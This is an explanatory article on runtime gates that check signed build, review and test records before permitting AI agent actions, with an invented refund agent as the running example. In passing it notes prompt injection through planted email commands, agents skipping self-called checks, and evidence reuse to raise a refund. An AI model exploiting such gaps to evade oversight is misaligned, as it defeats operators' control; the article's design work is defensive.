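# Using provenance and testing records to permit or block AI agent actions at runtime

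## What is a runtime gate, and where did the idea come from?

A runtime gate is software outside an AI agent that allows, limits, escalates or blocks an action before it takes effect. An agent is a language model together with its instructions, tools, memory and surrounding software, and it can do things such as send email, edit files or pay out money. Many gates check only the proposed action. Some also read signed records of how people built, tested and reviewed the agent, and permit more or less depending on what those records show. People checked records of this kind before they ran AI agents. By 2019, Google was checking them before starting its own internal services.

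### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a program around it to act. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how this program and the model interact for Claude models. The operator's program sends the model a user's message and a list of tools, with a description of the inputs each tool accepts. If the model selects a tool, it returns a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, such as a refund tool and an amount of $85. The program extracts the arguments, runs the operation and sends the result back. The model then makes another call or writes its final answer. The model never executes anything itself, and it never receives the tool's code.

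That leaves a gap between request and execution, where the operator can put a gate. But some tools, such as web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's own servers. Those operations have usually finished before the operator's program receives anything, so a gate in that program would be too late to block them. The operator can still decide whether to enable those tools at all.

A developer could instead instruct the agent never to refund more than $200. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), such an instruction makes some actions less likely but does not stop one that the agent proposes anyway. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a gate for agents that sits outside the model for security reasons. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that nobody can predict a model's output with certainty,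 and that an attacker can plant commands in an email or a tool's output that the model then follows (prompt injection), so the model can't be relied on to enforce its own limits. The model can reach the outside world only through the program that runs its tools, so AWS puts the check there. If the agent itself decides when to call the checking service, it can also skip the call, and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* counts a rule as enforced only when no action can run without passing through the check.

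The AWS gate became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The gate denies anything that no rule permits, and it logs its decisions. In AWS's tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, the only rule permits refunds under $1,000, so a request for $500 goes through and a request for $2,000 fails. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a comparable control point. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes how a user can attach a script that runs before a tool call and can block it, for instance when a shell command would delete a whole directory.

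A gate can allow or deny an action, but it can also modify the action, defer it until more information arrives, or require further authorization. Errico (2026) specifies these five outcomes in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*.

The running example is a customer-support agent that issues refunds. The agent and its figures are invented. Its developers tested it on 300 scenarios, all in English, with refunds up to $200 and a simulated payment tool, and it made no wrong refunds. Once deployed, it will issue 2,000 refunds a day. At a steady rate, it will take less than four hours to handle as many refunds as the whole test covered.

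The rule in the AWS tutorial would let this agent pay out $900. Nobody has tested the agent above $200, but the rule checks only the payout amount, not the test record. A gate that took testing into account would need that record in a form that software can check.

### What a gate can read

Three ordinary computer security techniques make such a record usable. The first, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares this string to a fingerprint because it depends on the entire contents of the file and nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same one. If someone changes a word in the refund agent's instructions, their hash changes, so a record that contains the hash refers to one exact version of the instructions.

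A signer uses a private key to create a digital signature for a piece of data, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Under NIST's definition of *digital signature*, a valid signature provides evidence of the data's origin and integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the data since it was signed. It doesn't provide evidence that the data are true, since a tester can produce a valid signature on a false report.

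An attestation is a signed statement by a named party, the attester, about a specific thing, for example that a particular build passed certain tests. The attester may be a person, a service or a device. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open specification for this kind of record, and its *Software attestations* compares attestations with bare signatures on files. A bare signature might indicate who made the file or that the file is fit for some purpose, so the signer and verifier have to agree on the meaning in advance. In an attestation, the attester writes out the meaning, and the signature shows only who wrote it. SLSA warns against confusing this with remote attestation, a hardware security term for a machine's proof of what software it is running.

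The gate compares all this with a policy, which is a machine-readable rule. The facts a policy uses can differ greatly in reliability. One AWS example permits bulk discounts only for platinum customers who order at least 50 items, and excludes certain products. The customer's tier comes from an identity token that the model cannot alter, but the number of items comes from the model's own tool call and may be wrong. An attestation resembles the token in that an agent without access to the signing key cannot forge a better test result.

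### Three moments, and two meanings of "provenance"

A gate can check a record at installation, at the start of a run, or before each action. The first two are admission checks, which happen once, before the agent starts work. For the refund agent, an installation check could confirm that a test record exists for this version. A startup check could catch a later edit to the instructions, because the hash would no longer match. Neither can take the customer or the amount into account, because there is no customer yet. A check before each action can use those facts, but it has to run 2,000 times a day.

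The distinction appears under several names. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a security design for agents' tools, separates vetting a tool from authorizing a particular call during a task. One reason to do both is that actions permitted individually can be harmful in sequence. For example, even if an agent has permission to read local files and use the network, *ToolGuardian* can deny an unauthorized network call that follows a read of sensitive data. Signed records can also be used after a tool is admitted. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) asks for fresh attestations before every action that an organization has designated as high-risk. Each attestation has an expiry time and is tied to a single request.

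"Provenance" also has two meanings, each used by a different group of researchers. Build provenance is the record of where an agent's code, model and configuration came from and how they were assembled. Data provenance is the record of where the information behind a particular action came from. The refund agent may have impeccable build provenance and still pay $180 because a stranger's email contained that number.

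*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) tracks data provenance. For every argument in a tool call, it records whether the value came from the user's request or from an earlier tool's output, and whether the agent copied it, derived it or made it up. It also separates trusted tools, such as the operator's own contact list, from untrusted ones, such as an inbox that anyone can write to. The agent itself reports these origins, but the system does not fully rely on its reports alone. In the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend provenance tracking to a graph of a whole run, drawing on a 2013 web standard for describing provenance and on much older work on information flow in secure computers. They caution that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, so even a complete trace of what caused a decision may not show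 that the decision was justified.

### Binary Authorization for Borg

The idea of checking software's build and test records before allowing it to run has a well-documented origin at Google. The company's services run on Borg, an internal system that distributes programs, or "jobs", across clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Google launches more than 4 billion containers (programs packaged with what they need to run) every week. In December 2019, Google published an account of Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), the check that protects this system.

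The motive was insider risk, meaning that an employee, or an outsider with an employee's stolen credentials, might start a program that reads users' data. Checking who submits the program does not help much, because insiders are often authorized to submit programs. The book chapter *Deploying Code*, by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues at Google, therefore recommends checking the program as well, under the heading "Verify Artifacts, Not Just People". An artifact is any piece of data in the process, such as a source file or a finished program.

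A Google Cloud document, last updated in May 2024, describes how a program goes from code review to running with access to protected data. An engineer other than the author reviews and approves the code. A central build system, isolated from the employees who use it, then compiles the program and issues signed build provenance, which lists the sources, other components, build settings and hashes of the output. The program goes into a container and runs as a job under a service identity. When Borg starts the job, it gives the job cryptographic credentials to prove that identity to other services. The job cannot access protected data without these credentials.

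BAB makes those credentials conditional. The owners of each service write a policy that specifies which code and configuration may run under the service's identity. By default, the program must be traceable to human-readable source in Google's repository, which generally implies that someone reviewed it, and settings must go through the same process as code. Changing the policy also requires a code change that a colleague has to review. When a new job arrives, Borg's central controller queries BAB, then issues the credential and starts the job only if it meets the policy. This applies even to an engineer with full authority to launch the service. Google described the change as a move from trusting an identity, and everyone able to use it, to trusting a specific piece of reviewed code.

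Test results fit into the same scheme. Google lists "Is the binary built from tested code?" among the checks BAB can run on a program. Spradlin and colleagues treat a test as a build whose output is "pass" or "fail" instead of a file, and they give "tests have passed" as a sample policy rule. They also describe a problem with looking up provenance records by hash. A hash identifies a file's contents but not its history, and a great many of Google's builds produced an empty file somewhere in their output, so millions of provenance records shared the empty file's hash. When none of the matching records met the policy, the engineer got a message saying, in effect, that all 497,129 had failed, which didn't help them fix anything. They recommend sending the record along with the artifact instead of looking it up in a database.

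BAB also checks jobs after they start. At least once a day, a process compares them with the current version of their policies. If it finds a mismatch, it notifies the service's owners, who have to deal with it, but the job keeps running in the meantime. Spradlin and colleagues give several reasons for checking again, including that policies change after a job has started and that the checking service may have been down when the job arrived. Many systems let requests through when the checker is down so that its outage doesn't stop everything else.

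BAB also has an emergency override, because an engineer repairing a broken service may need to run code that nobody has reviewed. The engineer sets a special flag and must submit a justification. BAB logs it with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and alerts both the central security team and the team that owns the service identity. *Deploying Code* says such events should be rare, because auditors could not pick out an attack among too many of them.

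Google first ran its policies in a mode that only reported violations, and Lees and Chuvakin recall that the operations team then spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. New projects now typically start enforcing policies almost immediately. The concepts have spread beyond Google through SLSA, which incorporates key parts of BAB, and through a commercial version for Google Cloud customers, which can keep logging policy violations after a program has started.

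In its 2024 description, Google Cloud names two kinds of work that do not suit human code review before deployment: high-frequency data analysis and the iterative development of machine-learning code. It says other controls compensate in those cases. Review is probably unsuitable because people who change and rerun code many times a day cannot wait for a reviewer each time. Agents pose a more serious problem than this.

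### When the admitted program is an agent

BAB establishes which code is running. For an ordinary program, this tells a reviewer a lot, because they can read the code and work out what it will do with a given input. Spradlin and colleagues concede that even then, code "probably won't always behave as expected."

An agent's behavior is far harder to predict from its code. Sequeira and colleagues attribute the difference to where the logic comes from. The model works out the sequence of steps at run time, from the user's request and whatever it encounters along the way, instead of following a sequence written by a programmer. It can call its tools in any combination. An email agent that can forward and delete messages can also forward one and then delete the original, which may be how an attacker removes the traces of a theft. A code reviewer can't reject that sequence because no line of code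 specifies it.

Google Cloud acknowledges that it often lacks the same review controls over changes that outside developers make to third-party code. A company that rents its language model from another firm has the same problem with the component that determines most of its agent's behavior. Even with full access to the model's internal numbers, an engineer could not tell from them what the model will do.

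Testing therefore has to do much of what code review does for ordinary software. There is also less time to catch problems. A daily sweep that ends in a message to the owners is reasonable for a service that runs for weeks, but the refund agent can make 2,000 payments between sweeps. Errico points out that tool calls, such as financial transactions, have immediate and often permanent effects.

Suppose the refund agent went through an admission check as strict as Google's. It would pass, because its code is traceable, its configuration was reviewed, and it completed 300 tests without a wrong refund. An hour later, a customer writes in Spanish and asks for $600 back. The files and their hashes haven't changed, but no test scenario resembled this request. A gate can react to it only by comparing the action with the tested conditions, meaning the tools, data, users, tasks, permissions and environment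 present during the test, so the test record has to describe them.

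## What can a record of testing and review say about an agent?

The standard formats for these records come from software supply-chain security, which protects programs from tampering on the way from programmer to user. They let a gate check that a particular version passed its tests and who signed the result. But they have no agreed field for test conditions such as the largest refund or the customers' language. A gate can use those conditions only if the developer adds them in a machine-readable form.

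### The in-toto statement

Many of these records share a layout from in-toto, an open-source framework whose stated scope is verifiable claims about any aspect of software production. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives each statement four fields. The `_type` field identifies the version of the layout, and `subject` lists the files the claim is about, with a hash for each. `predicateType` identifies the kind of claim, such as a test result, and `predicate` holds the details. The attester then signs the whole statement.

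A verifier matches subjects to files only by hash, and the name beside the hash is optional. The claim applies to each listed file separately, which causes a problem for an agent made of many files. If the refund agent's developers list its instructions and its code as two subjects, and someone later pairs the same instructions with new code, the old record still matches the instructions. The developers can avoid this by making the only subject a manifest, a file that lists the hash of every part of the agent.

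The predicate for test results has six fields, according to pkg.go.dev's *predicate* (2026), which documents autogov, a tool that generates such records. The fields are the overall result (PASSED, WARNED or FAILED), the test configuration, a web link, and separate lists of the tests that passed, gave warnings or failed. In an example by in-toto's maintainers, published by SLSA (2023), the configuration is a single test file, identified by its hash. The list of passed tests has two entries, one for that file on Ubuntu and one for it on Windows.

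For the refund agent, the list would contain 300 scenario names. The gate can't compare a name like "late-delivery-017" with a request for $600. The amounts and the language are in the scenario file, which the record identifies by hash, but somebody would have to open the file and work out what range it covers. The record also has no field for the test date.

Adding a field to narrow what a test covered, such as `maxRefund: 200`, works only if the gate recognizes that field, because in-toto's parsing rules require software to ignore fields it doesn't recognize. A newer gate would apply the limit and block the $600 refund, but an older gate would ignore the limit, find the PASSED result, and pay the refund. SLSA advises against extensions of this kind in its own build records, on the principle that ignoring an extra field should never turn a denial into an approval.

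A new predicate type prevents an older gate from accepting the record by mistake, because the gate checks for a known type and will not find one. Similarly, when Autogov's developers added evidence to their code review record that the review requirement had applied without a gap, they also changed the record's type identifier so that older verifiers would not accept it as proof of something they could not check. If the new field is missing, their software treats the requirement as not having applied continuously.

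### Build provenance and review records

SLSA's build provenance is another in-toto predicate, with two main parts. The build definition lists the inputs: the kind of build, the parameters set by users and by the build platform, and the dependencies the build fetched, with their hashes. The run details identify the platform and can include the start and finish times. A verifier has to check that the user-set parameters match what it expects, since SLSA treats them as untrusted, and that the signer is allowed to sign for the platform. For example, GitHub can sign for builds on its own service but not on Google's.

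How much this record is worth depends on how hard it is to forge. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels in version 1.2 of the specification:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Provenance exists, possibly unsigned | Catches mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs it | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from users' build steps | Tampering during the build |

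SLSA Level 3 provenance would give good evidence that the refund agent's package came from the expected source files. But its list of dependencies is a best effort and covers only what the platform fetched during the build. If the agent downloads the current refund rules each morning, or sends its requests to a model at another company, neither is a build input. SLSA also does not cover code quality or producers who deliberately make malicious software.

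Version 1.2 of SLSA has separate levels for source code. At the highest, Level 4, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to agree to the final version of a change, including any edits made during the review. An organization may permanently exempt a trusted automated contributor. Reviews should cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code. If the refund agent's instructions are in the repository, the requirement covers them too.

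A review record can contain very little information. The one in the 2023 example has only a result, a link and a time. A gate can use it to confirm that a review took place, but not whether the reviewers ran the agent or only read a changed sentence in its instructions. According to Autogov's documentation, neither in-toto nor SLSA has a standard predicate for source review, so several projects have defined their own. A gate that accepts review records from two suppliers may therefore have to interpret two formats.

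### Verification summaries

Checking all these records takes work, and a supplier may not want to show them to customers. SLSA's verification summary lets one party do the checking and sign the outcome. The summary records the verifier, the time of the check, the software, the policy, and a result of PASSED or FAILED, along with the levels the software reached. It can also list the hashes of the attestations the verifier examined. According to SLSA, the purpose is delegation, so that anyone who trusts the verifier can rely on its decision without seeing the underlying records.

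Some properties don't fit into levels, so SLSA defines two labels for them. One is for source code that two trusted people reviewed, and the other is for software that at least two independently operated platforms built with the same result. Verifiers can also add their own labels. The refund agent's verifier could add `REFUND_TESTS_PASSED`, but a gate's owner would have to read the verifier's policy to learn what it means.

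For an agent, the summary leaves out too much. A verifier might examine a detailed test record, find that it meets the policy, and issue a summary marked PASSED that omits the $200 limit. The summary's date can also mislead. In a demonstration on the SLSA site, the end user's software rejects summaries older than a set age, such as 24 hours. That age is measured from the time of the check, so a summary issued this morning can be based on tests from last spring.

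### Model signing and AI bills of materials

Model signing applies the same techniques to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a specification for it in 2025. The signer hashes each file in the model and signs the list of hashes, so a user can confirm that nobody has altered or swapped a file. This works for a company that runs the model itself, but a company that uses a provider's model over the internet has no files to hash and can record only the name and version the provider gives it.

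A software bill of materials is an inventory of a program's components. SLSA compares it to an ingredient label, and its own levels to the food-safety rules that make the label credible. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX, and an in-toto statement can carry either one. CycloneDX added a model card for AI models in 2023, with fields for performance measurements, intended users, use cases and technical limitations. SPDX added an AI profile in 2024 that covers training information, metrics, limitations and a safety risk assessment.

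These fields come closer to describing the tested conditions than anything in the test-result predicate, but much of their content is prose for human readers. A gate would need a note such as "not evaluated on Spanish-language requests" to be recorded as a list of tested languages. The fields also mainly describe the model, whereas the refund agent's developers tested a model together with particular instructions, tools and permissions.

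### What is missing for agents

The refund agent's developers would need fields for the tools, permissions and users involved in testing, because all three affect how far a result applies outside the test. If the test agent could only look up orders and make payments, the result is weak evidence of how the same agent would behave after someone connects it to email. If the test payment tool refused anything above $200, the agent may have tried to pay more and been unable to. Scripted customers written by the developers may also be more polite and coherent than real ones.

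The record should also state how much effort went into attacking the agent, because a lack of successful attacks means little if nobody tried any. A language model can respond differently to the same request, so the record should give the number of runs per scenario as well as the number of scenarios. It should identify the grader, which may be a person, a script or another language model, because each makes different mistakes. Finally, it should describe known failures. The test-result format can name a failed test, but the name may not show how serious the failure was, such as whether the agent sent money to a stranger or made a spelling mistake in a greeting.

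### The Trust Certificate

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a signed record designed for agents. The record starts from an operational envelope, the stated limits within which an agent is approved to act. The envelope is a tuple of five parts, ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩. The table applies it to the refund agent.

| Part | Meaning | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
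| Π | Permitted actions | Look up orders, issue refunds, pass a case to a person |
| Σ | Subject areas | Orders and refunds |
| Φ | Safety properties that must always hold | Never refund the same item twice |
| Γ | Regulations that limit its decisions | Consumer refund law |
| Λ | Level of autonomy | L2: acts alone within limits, escalates when unsure |

The autonomy levels range from L0, where a person approves every action, to L3, where the agent acts alone inside the envelope and reports afterwards. Higher levels require more test scenarios and a higher pass rate. A run complies with the envelope if, at every step, the action is in Π, the subject is within Σ, and every rule in Φ and Γ holds.

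The Trust Certificate is a tuple ⟨E, S, R, V, t, sig⟩, where E is the envelope, S the set of test scenarios, R the result of each scenario, V the verdict, t the time, and sig a signature that ties the certificate to one version of the agent. The verdict is Approved if the agent passed at least 95% of the scenarios, Conditional if it passed at least 80% but less than 95%, and Rejected if it passed less than 80%. A human operator must review a Conditional agent before deployment, and a deployment gate blocks a Rejected one.

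The refund agent would get Approved. An agent that failed 15 of the 300 scenarios would also get Approved, even if it paid a thief in all 15, because the pass rate weights every scenario equally. Tuan and Sanyal call the two thresholds illustrative and have not calibrated them against real incidents. A later section covers the statistical side of how far any pass rate can justify a permission.

The certificate also has to meet four design requirements. Freshness means that it expires after a set period, and that a change to the agent's code or to the rules behind the tests requires new testing. Version binding means that the signature covers the code hash, the model version and the version of those rules, so changing any of them invalidates the certificate. Non-transferability means that the certificate applies to only one agent. Completeness means that the scenarios must test at least 95%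 of the applicable regulations.

Version binding doesn't cover the agent's instructions and tool settings unless the developers count them as code. That would be a serious omission, since Tuan and Sanyal created the faulty agents for their own experiment by changing the instructions.

The envelope also describes what the agent is allowed to do, which can differ from what anyone tested. An organization could permit refunds up to $1,000 but test them only up to $200. The certificate would include the test scenarios, so a careful reader could notice the gap. The completeness requirement would not reveal it, because it counts regulations, not refund amounts.

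### How well did the tests cover the rules?

Tuan and Sanyal generate their scenarios from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts, regulations and roles. For each regulation, their algorithm creates at least two scenarios, one where the agent should apply the rule correctly and one where it should catch a violation. If a rule has a numeric threshold, such as the US requirement to report cash transactions over $10,000, the algorithm adds cases just above and below the threshold. It then adds scenarios that involve business calculations and attacks.

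A pilot compared this approach with three simpler ways of having a language model write the scenarios. The baseline gave the model only the agent's role and the industry. The second crossed five customer personas with six kinds of scenario, and the third gave the model passages from the ontology as plain text. Each of the four methods generated 30 scenarios per run, with three runs in each of five settings (US fintech, insurance and healthcare, and Vietnamese banking and insurance), for a total of 1,800 scenarios. Coverage was measured against a checklist of 125 requirements compiled from statutes and regulations, 25 for each setting. A language model judged whether any scenario tested each requirement.

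| Method | Mean coverage of the checklist | Difference from ontology method |
|---|---|---|
| Structured ontology | 48.3% | – |
| Ontology as plain text | about 45% | Not significant |
| Role and industry only | about 41% | Not significant |
| Personas | 33.1% | Significant |

The ontology method clearly beat the personas. It beat them again when two other models, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 4 26B, wrote the scenarios, although its coverage fell to 30.1% and 40.3%. The evidence that it beats a plain prompt is weak, and the ontology's structure may add little to coverage beyond what its text contributes. The judge also rated the ontology scenarios the most specific to their industry, at 4.77 out of 5.

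The ontology suites were no better at finding faults. Tuan and Sanyal planted 25 errors in agents' instructions, for example by changing a Vietnamese threshold for overdue loans from 10 days to 30. The ontology suites contained a scenario that should have exposed the error in 55% of cases, against 57% to 64% for the other methods, but these differences were not significant. When Tuan and Sanyal ran the scenarios against the faulty agents, the ontology suites caught 40% of the errors, the lowest share of the four methods. The share was higher with scenarios from the other two models, at 51% and 56%. Fault detection matters more than coverage for a gate, because a test that mentions a regulation but misses a violation of it still adds to the pass rate.

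The best average coverage was 48.3%, about half of the 95% that the certificate requires. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the certificate's figure is a share of the regulations in the ontology and the pilot's is a share of the items on a separate checklist. Small suites might also explain part of the gap, because testing 25 regulations with two scenarios each would take 50 scenarios, and each suite had 30. But larger suites may not be enough, since the three ontology suites for Vietnamese banking had 90 scenarios between them and covered only 14 of the 25 requirements.

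Tuan and Sanyal disclose several weaknesses in the measurement. The same person designed the ontology and the checklist, so the checklist is not an independent standard. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the scenarios in the main pilot and judged them throughout, and it may favor its own work. Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform. None of the agents in the pilot reached the 0.95 pass rate for approval.

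Much of the system was also still a proposal. The paper describes the deployment gate and the program that would run the scenarios in isolation as "proposed designs", and the platform still generated scenarios from templates with manual curation. Other passages seem inconsistent with this. The introduction describes an agent at a Vietnamese bank that missed two matches against a United Nations sanctions list until "the simulation gate" flagged a rule that stripped the accents from Vietnamese names, and according to the conclusion, the framework already produces signed certificates. The pilot tested ways of writing scenarios, but not whether the certificate or the gate makes agents safer.

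### A test record for the refund agent

A usable record can combine an in-toto statement, the envelope idea and the missing conditions. Here is a simplified one for the refund agent, with invented details. In practice, each entry would be a separate machine-readable field, and the tester's signature would cover the whole record.

```
Subject:           manifest of refund agent, version 14
                   (SHA-256 hash: 7c1e...)
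Predicate type:    agent-test-record, version 1
Result:            PASSED
Test dates:        November 2-4, 2026
Expires:           February 4, 2027
Model:             name and version given by the provider
Tools:             order lookup (test copy), payment (simulated)
Permissions:       read orders, issue refunds
Refund range:      $5 to $200
Languages:         English
Users:             scripted customers, written by the developers
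Scenarios:         300
Runs per scenario: 1
Attacks tried:     none
Grader:            script comparing each payout with the refund rules
Wrong refunds:     0
Known failures:    refused 4 valid refunds
Failure list:      complete
```

The gate can use some of these entries immediately. For example, a $600 request is outside the refund range, and a newly connected email tool is not on the tool list. The language entry is useful only if something else identifies the language of the customer's message. The description of the users is even harder to turn into a rule, but a person deciding how much to let the agent pay would want to know it.

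The simulation also limits what the record shows. If the test payment tool always responded immediately, the agent never had to decide whether to retry a payment that had timed out but might already have gone through. The grader checked only payouts, so the result of zero wrong refunds is not evidence about what the agent wrote to customers.

The last line is based on autogov's records of code scans, which indicate whether the list of findings is complete or cut short. Without it, a short list of failures could mean that the agent did well or that the tester left some failures out. The entry for attacks has a similar purpose. If the developers omitted it, a gate might treat the agent as if it had resisted attempts to trick it, so the policy should treat a missing entry as "none".

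## How does a gate turn records into a decision?

Before the refund agent's test record can block a payment, software has to obtain the record, check that it is genuine and current, and compare it with the payment the agent wants to make. Salfeld-Nebgen set out such a procedure in June 2026, with a proof-of-concept implementation, and modeled it on the way institutions control what powerful people do. For example, a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration, each from a different authority, but nobody supervises the doctor's reasoning.

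### The attestation hub

In this model, the agent has no credentials for high-risk actions, so it can't carry them out itself. It works as a courier, collecting evidence and delivering it to a hub that makes the decision. There are four steps:

1. The agent declares what it intends to do. The hub returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the attestations it requires.
2. The agent contacts the independent services that can supply them, which Salfeld-Nebgen calls oracles. Each service checks one condition and signs the result with its own key, together with the identifier and an expiry time.
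3. The agent submits the attestations. The hub verifies them and applies its policy to the facts they contain.
4. If the policy permits the action, the hub either carries it out or gives the agent a signed token with a narrow scope. It also adds the decision to a log in which later changes are detectable.

The main example is an agent trying to release a software feature it has finished to users. It needs attestations from the automated test system, the code review system and a security scanner. The test system's attestation contains the identifier `int-7f3a` and an expiry time, and records that the tests passed with 94.2% coverage (the share of the code that they ran).

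Before the hub looks at any of these facts, it verifies each signature against a public key that the source registered in advance. It confirms that the identifier matches the declared intent, which prevents the agent from reusing evidence from another release. It then checks that no attestation has expired and that none is missing. If any of these checks fails, the hub rejects the request. Otherwise it combines the facts and evaluates this policy:

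| Source | Fact | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Test system | Tests passed | Yes |
| Test system | Coverage | At least 80% |
| Code review | Approvals | At least 2 |
| Code review | Unresolved comments | 0 |
| Security scan | Critical vulnerabilities | 0 |
| Security scan | High-severity vulnerabilities | 0 |

All six conditions must hold, so coverage of 94.2% can't make up for a single high-severity vulnerability. Like the AWS gate, the hub denies anything that no rule permits.

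The evaluation is also deterministic, so the same facts and policy always produce the same decision. An auditor can repeat it later from the log. No language model takes part, so an attacker can't get an exception through persuasion. But a deterministic evaluation doesn't correct wrong facts, so if the scanner misses a vulnerability, the hub will approve the release every time.

### One refund, two outcomes

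The tests in that example cover the software the agent is trying to release, not the agent. To control the refund agent, the hub would also need evidence about that agent. Suppose a test registry holds the record for version 14, an order system records what customers have paid, and the support platform identifies the language of each message.

A customer writes in English and asks for $140 back. The agent declares its intent to refund $140 on a particular order, and the hub issues an identifier. The hub should tie the identifier to the order and the amount as well as to the type of action. Otherwise, the agent could collect evidence for a $140 refund and then request $600. A second customer writes in Spanish and asks for $600. The hub applies the same policy to both:

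| Condition | Source of the fact | $140, English | $600, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 14 passed its tests | Test registry | Yes | Yes |
| The test record is still valid | Test registry | Yes | Yes |
| The amount is in the tested range, $5 to $200 | Test registry, declared intent | Yes | **No** |
| The language is one that the developers tested | Test registry, support platform | Yes | **No** |
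| The customer paid and has had no refund | Order system | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | | Allow | Block |

For the first customer, the hub makes the payment or issues a token that covers only that payment. The policy denies the second customer's refund even though every signature is valid and nothing is missing or out of date.

An ordinary rule with a $200 limit would also have stopped the $600 payment. The advantage of reading the record is that the limit depends on what has been tested. If the developers test refunds up to $700 in Spanish, the new record raises the limit without anyone rewriting the policy. If nobody repeats the tests, the permission ends when the record expires.

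The developers signed the test record in November, so it can't contain an identifier that the hub created today. The registry has to look up the record and sign a new attestation that repeats its limits and dates. That attestation might expire after five minutes, while the test record remains valid until February 4, 2027. The policy has to check both dates. Otherwise, the hub could accept a new attestation based on an expired test record. The hub also has to verify that the agent making the request is version 14, which the next section covers.

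A shop that processes 2,000 refunds a day, with three attestations for each, would produce 6,000 attestations a day. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that this overhead may be disproportionate for routine operations. The shop might use the full procedure only for large refunds.

### Between allow and block

Blocking the $600 refund could be unfair to a customer who is owed the money. A gate could instead set a lower limit. The refund agent's record lists no attack tests, so a cautious policy might let it pay up to $50 on its own and require approval above that. The gate could also modify the request, one of Errico's five outcomes, by reducing the amount. It would then have to notify the agent of the change, or the agent might promise the customer $600 and pay $200.

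*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026), which concerns insurance claims, loans and similar commitments, describes a larger set of outcomes. Its controller can allow an action, allow it under observation, request specific missing evidence, send the action to a reviewer, pause it until some condition is resolved, or deny it. If an action has already taken effect and later proves invalid, the controller can order a rollback. The choice depends partly on whether the action can be undone. Given the same doubt, the controller might allow cancellable store credit under observation but send an irreversible bank transfer to a human reviewer.

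A gate can also send an action to a restricted environment first. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) describes "simulate first" as one outcome, which applied to 20 of the 96 cases in its benchmark. For the refund agent, this could mean running the Spanish request against the simulated payment tool and showing a person the result before any money moves.

Human approval works only if the action waits for it. Wang therefore records how enforceable each approval was. In the strongest class, a gate could pause the action before it had any effect. In the second, another system enforced the decision and supplied a receipt. In the third, the agent's own platform completed the action without a firm review step, and in the fourth, evidence arrived only after the action. Without this label, an auditor might mistake a note added after a payment for permission to make it.

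Reviewing escalated requests also takes time. If the gate escalated 5% of the refund agent's requests and each review took five minutes, reviewers would spend more than eight hours a day on them. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, counts human review as available only if a qualified person can complete it before the deadline. If nobody can, the action waits or stops, and it is never approved automatically because a review is late. An approval also covers only the exact versions of the rules, components, inputs and outputs that the reviewer saw, so it is void if any of them changes before the action.

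### Missing, expired and revoked records

Salfeld-Nebgen's hub rejects a request if an attestation is missing or out of date. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, an open specification for a gate that checks a signed credential, the passport, before every tool call. The gate likewise blocks the call if the passport is invalid, expired or suspended, or if no policy is available. The specification also allows the gate to send a request to a person, but the reference software does not yet implement this.

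Other designs send an action to a person when evidence is missing. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) gives deny precedence over review, and review precedence over allow. A matching deny rule blocks the action regardless of anything else. Otherwise, the action goes to a person if a rule requires review, if required evidence is missing or unacceptable, or if no rule matches. All other actions are allowed automatically. Evidence must also be of the required type, so ten weak documents can't replace one approved change record.

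Under this ordering, removing evidence can never create permission, so the refund agent gains nothing by withholding a document. Suppose the agent has a valid test record and the gate would allow a payment. If the record expires, the decision changes from allow to review, unless another accepted record meets the same requirement.

If an expired test record triggers review instead of denial, all 2,000 refunds would go to human reviewers on the same day, and most would wait. The shop would do better to repeat the tests before the record expires, or to write a much lower fallback limit into the policy in advance.

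Mohsenzadegan and colleagues report no wrongly allowed actions in 60,000 synthetic cases, with 98.9% of all decisions correct. They also ran several systems on 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulation, which two people then judged independently. The rule-based gates were more cautious than the people, and a language model, Gemma 4 31B, came closer to the human decisions. A drawback of deterministic rules is that they send people cases that a person would have found easy.

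Missing policies can be harder to notice than a missing document. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, its Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source gate, denies an action if an error occurs during policy evaluation. But if a developer installs the toolkit and forgets to load any policies, it allows every action by default, and the dashboard can still display the agent as "governed". A strict mode reverses this default, and Microsoft recommends it for production use.

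A test record can prove unreliable before its expiry date. Suppose the refund agent's developers discover on December 10 that their simulated payment tool was faulty. The test record is valid until February, so they need a way to revoke it. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) uses an append-only revocation log for the signed contracts that define what an agent may do. Every action with an effect must fall within the contract's validity period, and the log must contain no revocation of the contract up to that time. The same mechanism would work for test records.

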